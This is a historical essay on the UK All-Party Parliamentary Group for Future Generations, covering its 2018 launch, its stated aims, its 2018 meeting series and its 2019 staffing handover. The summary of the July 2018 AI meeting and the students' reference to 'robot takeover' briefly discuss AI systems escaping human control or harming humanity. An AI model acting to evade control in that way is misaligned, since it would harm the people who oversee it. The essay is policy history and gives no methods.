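The group has since left the Register and returned, according to *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025). Sam Hilton, who wrote the retrospective, began running the secretariat with Caroline Baylon in 2019, and Baylon later took over. She had to stop work in early 2024 because of a family emergency, and there was not enough steady funding to hire a replacement. The group lost its registration that March, which showed a weakness of APPGs in practice: they can disappear without a government abolishing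 them.

Baylon resumed the work in mid-2025, and by November the group was back on the Register, had new officers and was holding events. It was probably still registered in early 2026. Parallel Parliament's page on the Communities of Inquiry across the Generations APPG, a group missing from the Register of 12 January 2026, directs readers to the Future Generations APPG as a possible alternative. This is weak evidence by itself, but it fits Hilton's account.

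## The January 2018 launch, the stated aims and the place of AI

The group held its public launch on the evening of Monday 22 January 2018. In *A Little Bit of Funding Goes a Long Way*, Hilton (2021) recalls that about forty people squeezed into a wood-panelled room in the Houses of Parliament that should have held no more than thirty. The student coordinators, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, had spent the summer of 2017 asking everyone they knew in policy for connections to MPs. Sam Hilton, then a civil servant and later the head of the secretariat, was among those they contacted, though he doubted that he had been much help.

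CSER announced that seventeen MPs and peers "from across the political spectrum" had joined Zeichner, the chair, but named only one of them, Rees. *To Save Generations Of Tomorrow, We Need To Change Political Decision-making Today*, published by five students in HuffPost the following week, named three more: Caroline Lucas of the Green Party and the Conservatives Heidi Allen and Lucy Frazer. Cheryl Gillan, also a Conservative, had been an officer since October, so the group had at least three Conservative MPs, although the rules required only one officer from the government side.

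Hilton and Angus Hanton both wrote eyewitness accounts of the launch. Neither gave the number of parliamentarians present or mentioned a speech by Zeichner or any other MP, though Hanton remarked on how many young people had come.

### The speeches

Rees opened by regretting the short-termism of British policy. He said that new technology and humans' destructive power had made the interests of future generations more important than ever. The technological risks he listed were biological, cyber and AI. Hanton, who gives the fullest account of the speeches, records nothing more about AI and gives more space to what Rees said about other species. Rees called mass extinctions "the sin for which future generations will least forgive us".

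Rees also thought that change was unlikely to start with politicians and would take a large public movement, as it had for gay rights and racial equality. This was an awkward thing to say at the launch of a parliamentary group. The comparison also has a weakness, because the people who stood to gain from those movements, unlike future generations, could join them.

David Runciman, the head of Cambridge's Department of Politics and International Studies, supported the cause but thought democracy made it very hard to advance. He argued that democracy gives power to people alive now, most of whom prefer "jam today rather than jam tomorrow". He concluded that a consensual approach would be drowned out. "This has to be contentious," he said, because the most important decisions always are.

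That advice fits poorly with the students' plan. They had chosen an APPG partly to build cross-party support, which they thought had kept Finland's committee alive. Both views may be right. Broad agreement probably helps a group survive, but a government that spends money on people in 2100 has to take it from people today, who will object.

Two speakers came from Hungary, where the office for future generations had lost much of its power in 2012. Marcel Szabó, who used to hold the post, said that up to half of all vertebrate species had gone extinct in 40 years and that the human population would reach 11 billion within 30 years. Both figures look wrong as Hanton reports them. The widely quoted statistic concerned the size of vertebrate populations, not the number of species, and the United Nations expected 11 billion people around 2100.

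Szabó mainly argued that law can do a great deal to protect future people. He cited Germany's Constitutional Court, which he said was putting legal checks in place, and asked the audience to imagine what countries could do with one per cent of their national income. In 2021 the court ruled that German climate policy breached the rights of future generations. The APPG organised a letter about the ruling to Britain's Attorney General (*APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, Brian and Hilton, 2021), whose office replied that Britain's existing mechanisms were sufficient.

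Katalin Sulyok, a head of department in the Hungarian office, described the more everyday work of campaigning for cleaner air and the removal of old pollution. She also wanted industrialists to set money aside for future clean-ups.

Onora O'Neill, a philosopher and member of the House of Lords, argued for thinking about duties instead of rights. She said duty had been the dominant idea a century earlier, but was discredited when patriotic duty led to the disaster of the First World War. By the 1960s people talked mainly about rights, and the rights of the living crowded out the interests of the unborn. Her argument does not depend on this very compressed history. A right normally needs a holder, and present decisions affect who will exist to hold it. A duty not to leave a ruined world behind is easier to state without identifying the people who will live in it.

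The students did not adopt her language. They asked in HuffPost who was defending the "human rights of children of the 22nd century", and the paid secretariat later included "the rights of future generations" in its mission.

Hanton, a co-founder of the Intergenerational Foundation, noticed that nobody at the launch compared short-termism with the way older generations had treated younger ones over housing, pensions and public debt, the kind of issues the foundation campaigns on. He thought this was because the speakers wanted to concentrate on future generations rather than young people already alive, not because they found the subject too contentious.

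Jones and colleagues had observed that British politicians already discussed debt and austerity in terms of what today's voters owed to future citizens, and saw a chance to build on this. The HuffPost article also gave the NHS, pensions and austerity as examples of costly short-term policy. Leaving these subjects out of the launch kept the group away from disputes between the parties, but it also meant omitting the kind of short-termism that most voters would have recognised.

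### The aims for different audiences

People connected with the group explained its purpose differently depending on whom they were addressing.

| Source and date | Purpose given | Mention of AI |
|---|---|---|
| CSER on the inaugural meeting, 2017 | Better discussion of future generations "and hence existential risk" | An example in one researcher's talk |
| FDSD, December 2017 | Cross-party dialogue on short-termism; representation of future generations | None |
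| CSER on the launch, January 2018 | Challenging short-termism; raising the profile of future generations' interests | None |
| Students in HuffPost, 2018 | Combating short-termism; a focus on "extreme technological risks" | "Intelligent robot takeover" |
| The group's website | Cross-party dialogue on short-termism; concern for future generations in policy | None |

The students were the most direct about technology. They wrote that robot takeover, global pandemics and unstoppable nuclear proliferation were "no longer just silly stuff of science fiction", and asked who in politics was listening to scientists. When CSER promoted the article on its website, it repeated the lines about short-termism and extreme technological risks but left out the mention of robot takeover. This was probably wise, because the science-fiction reputation that had worried Huw Price was still a problem, and "robot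 takeover" suggests an uprising of machines with bodies, which was not the danger he and Tallinn had described.

AI also does not fit well with the students' complaint about short-term thinking. They gave politicians some credit for dealing with fossil fuels, workplace automation and air pollution, but said this work looked only 20 to 30 years ahead and ignored risks likely to appear in 100 years. Nick Bostrom told the group six months later that a superior general AI might emerge within a few decades. If so, many people already alive would face the danger, and a politician would not need to care about the 22nd century to take it seriously.

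The group only partly adopted the paper's recommendation of an explicit technological mandate. In December 2017 FDSD quoted "catastrophic and existential risks arising from emerging technologies" as one of the issues the group had identified. This is close to the paper's recommendation, but it was listed after climate change and public health, and the aims themselves were about short-termism and representation. The group later shortened the phrase on its website to "catastrophic and existential risks" and added that rapid technological change made long-term thinking more important. This wording did not require the officers to spend time on technology. An APPG sets its own agenda, so the choice of events mattered more.

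The broad wording allowed MPs to join out of concern about climate change, or a general dislike of short-termism, without having an opinion about AI. Lord Bird, who founded the magazine *The Big Issue* after being homeless in early life, was co-chair by March 2019. He became interested in the subject because he thought a government that planned ahead could stop people from falling into poverty. A group devoted to the risk of human extinction would probably have appealed to him less.

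The 2019–20 impact report by the secretariat of the APPG for Future Generations differs in emphasis from the website, which presents existential risk as one example of what short-termism neglects. The secretariat wrote that the students' paper had made a case for better policy on future generations "as a route to reducing existential risk", which makes the broad cause a means to the narrower one. The report was partly for funders, several of whom supported work on existential risk.

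CSER had stated the connection publicly in 2017, and Hanton, an outsider, wrote after the launch that the Cambridge group's background was in existential threats, so the agenda was not hidden. It is less clear that the route works, because a member who supports long-term planning in general may never do anything about engineered viruses or AI. Sam Hilton partly shares this concern in his 2025 retrospective, where he says that more specific work on specific risks might have had more impact. But the secretariat credits Rees and 16 other members with persuading the House of Lords in 2020 to set up a special committee on risk assessment and risk management, and a narrower group might have struggled to find 17 parliamentarians to make that request.

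### The events of 2018

CSER had expected the group to hold its first event towards the end of 2017, but the January launch is the earliest public event on record. In April FDSD reported that the group planned speaker events, discussion roundtables, briefings on catastrophic risks, and networking for parliamentarians, academics and industry over the next twelve months. The APPG for Future Generations lists five meetings between June and December 2018, on infrastructure, AI, biotechnology and pandemics, environmental resources, and nuclear risks. CSER called the series "Managing Technological Risk". The students and their supporters had talked mostly about short-termism in public, but they chose mostly CSER's subjects for the meetings.

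The series began on 5 June with a talk by Lord Harris on "black sky" hazards, events that could cut off electricity across a large area. According to CSER's report, he described possible causes ranging from terrorism and cyber-attack to solar storms. In 1996 the IRA had plotted to disrupt six major substations serving London, and in 2015 Storm Desmond cut off power to more than 100,000 people. Harris also described how other services would fail after a power cut. Hospitals have backup power but depend on water and transport, which may not have it, and the batteries on mobile phone masts last only hours. He argued that companies had made infrastructure cheaper and more efficient by removing the spare capacity that would help it survive a shock.

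Julius Weitzdörfer of CSER then applied the three "tragedies" from his inaugural talk to infrastructure, which he called a classic shared resource that suffers from underinvestment. He also made concrete requests, including that Britain renew the contract for the European satellites that warn of solar flares.

#### The meeting on AI

The group held its one meeting specifically on AI, "How do we make AI safe for humans?", jointly with the APPG on Artificial Intelligence on Thursday 19 July 2018, in the Attlee Suite of the House of Commons. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* dates the meeting to 2017, but the group did not exist then, and 19 July fell on a Thursday in 2018. Rees chaired the meeting and asked the audience to imagine how people in the 22nd century would look back on AI.

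Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and former deputy chief technology officer in Barack Obama's White House, expected AI to remain narrow, with each system intelligent in only one domain, such as driving or chess, so he foresaw a series of small shocks rather than an intelligence explosion. He thought people might lose control by building systems too complex and interconnected to understand or secure, but he did not expect machines to seize it. He also expected people to use machines against each other in war and through surveillance. He advised governments to experiment while the problems were still growing slowly. The general-purpose language models of the 2020s count against his forecast of narrow AI, but not against his warnings about weapons and surveillance.

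Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath also doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, but for a different reason. She argued that intelligence is computation, which needs time, space and energy, so physical limits apply to any AI system. She was more worried about inequality. AI would reduce the value of skills people had spent years acquiring and so make individuals easier to replace. She thought a universal basic income could make matters worse by making individuals and their communities even less important. She also wanted companies to remain legally responsible for their AI products, because the justice system can deter people but not machines.

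Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed with both about the likely course of AI. He said AI was already becoming more general, and cited deep learning, in which algorithms learn from raw data without people first breaking the problem into parts. If people made algorithms arbitrarily powerful without being able to ensure that they did what was intended, he said, the systems would almost certainly harm humanity sooner or later. He thought this problem received far too few resources. He also feared an arms race between countries or companies, and said that people might wrong the machines. Many people think that mice can suffer and deserve some protection, but nobody had criteria for deciding when to ask whether the same is true of a digital mind.

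Shahar Avin of CSER, the last speaker, argued that AI posed many different risks and asked which parts of the technology governments could regulate. He had little hope for regulating algorithms, because ideas spread. Hardware was easier to regulate because some countries had much more of it than others, but governments knew little about how people were using it. Regulation of data was already a subject of public debate. The fourth possibility, influencing the education and employment of AI specialists, was closest to what governments ordinarily do. He thought Britain had plenty of talent but could easily lose it to other countries, and that its government treated AI skills as a matter of economic growth and paid little attention to risk.

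CSER said the panel offered "practical guidelines", but the experts disagreed about whether the central danger was real. Only Bostrom made the argument that had brought CSER's founders together. The disagreement may have been useful to parliamentarians new to the subject, and it makes the meeting hard to describe as lobbying for one view.

AI was therefore one of the group's main technological concerns but did not dominate its work. One of the five meetings was about AI, and AI was one of the three risks Rees listed. Some of the people involved cared about it more than this suggests. According to her CSER profile, Beth Barnes, who appears in CSER's photograph of the founding team, had a particular interest in machine learning. The group did not later become an AI safety group. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors from before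 the 2024 general election, includes risks from large language models among the themes the group "would like to explore" with more money.

#### The meeting on pandemics

Another meeting, held less than two years before Covid-19 reached Britain, was about whether the country was prepared for a global pandemic. APPG for Future Generations' *Bio-Technologies and Pandemics* dates it to Tuesday 27 November, though the group's list of events puts it in September. The speakers were David Heymann of the think tank Chatham House, Piers Millett of the Future of Humanity Institute and Catherine Rhodes of CSER. Heymann began by praising Britain's global health strategy as world-leading.

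### The handover in March 2019

Stokes and Jones ran the secretariat while studying for their degrees, and by 2018 they had exams and deadlines approaching. Hilton encouraged them to look for a small grant to pay somebody. They raised £28,000 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. In late 2018 the secretariat chose Hilton and Caroline Baylon as its successors. They took over in March 2019, with Hilton working four days a week and Baylon one.

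The group then had 23 parliamentarians on its list, only five more than CSER had announced at the launch fourteen months earlier. Bambos Charalambous had replaced Zeichner as chair. According to the secretariat's report for 2019–20, the group had held events about every three months, which had attracted plenty of outside guests but few parliamentarians.

The secretariat wrote the impact reports about its own work, partly to show funders what their money had achieved. A weak starting point made the later growth look better, so the comment on attendance should be treated with some caution. It is still believable, because the published accounts of the AI meeting name no parliamentarian except Rees, and Parliament was increasingly busy with Brexit. The secretariat also claimed that without paid staff the group would have shrunk and probably not survived the 2019 general election. Nobody can test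 this, but the group was fragile when it relied on two students who still had degrees to finish.

Under the paid secretariat, membership reached 80 in June 2020 and 108 in June 2021, by Brian and Hilton's count.
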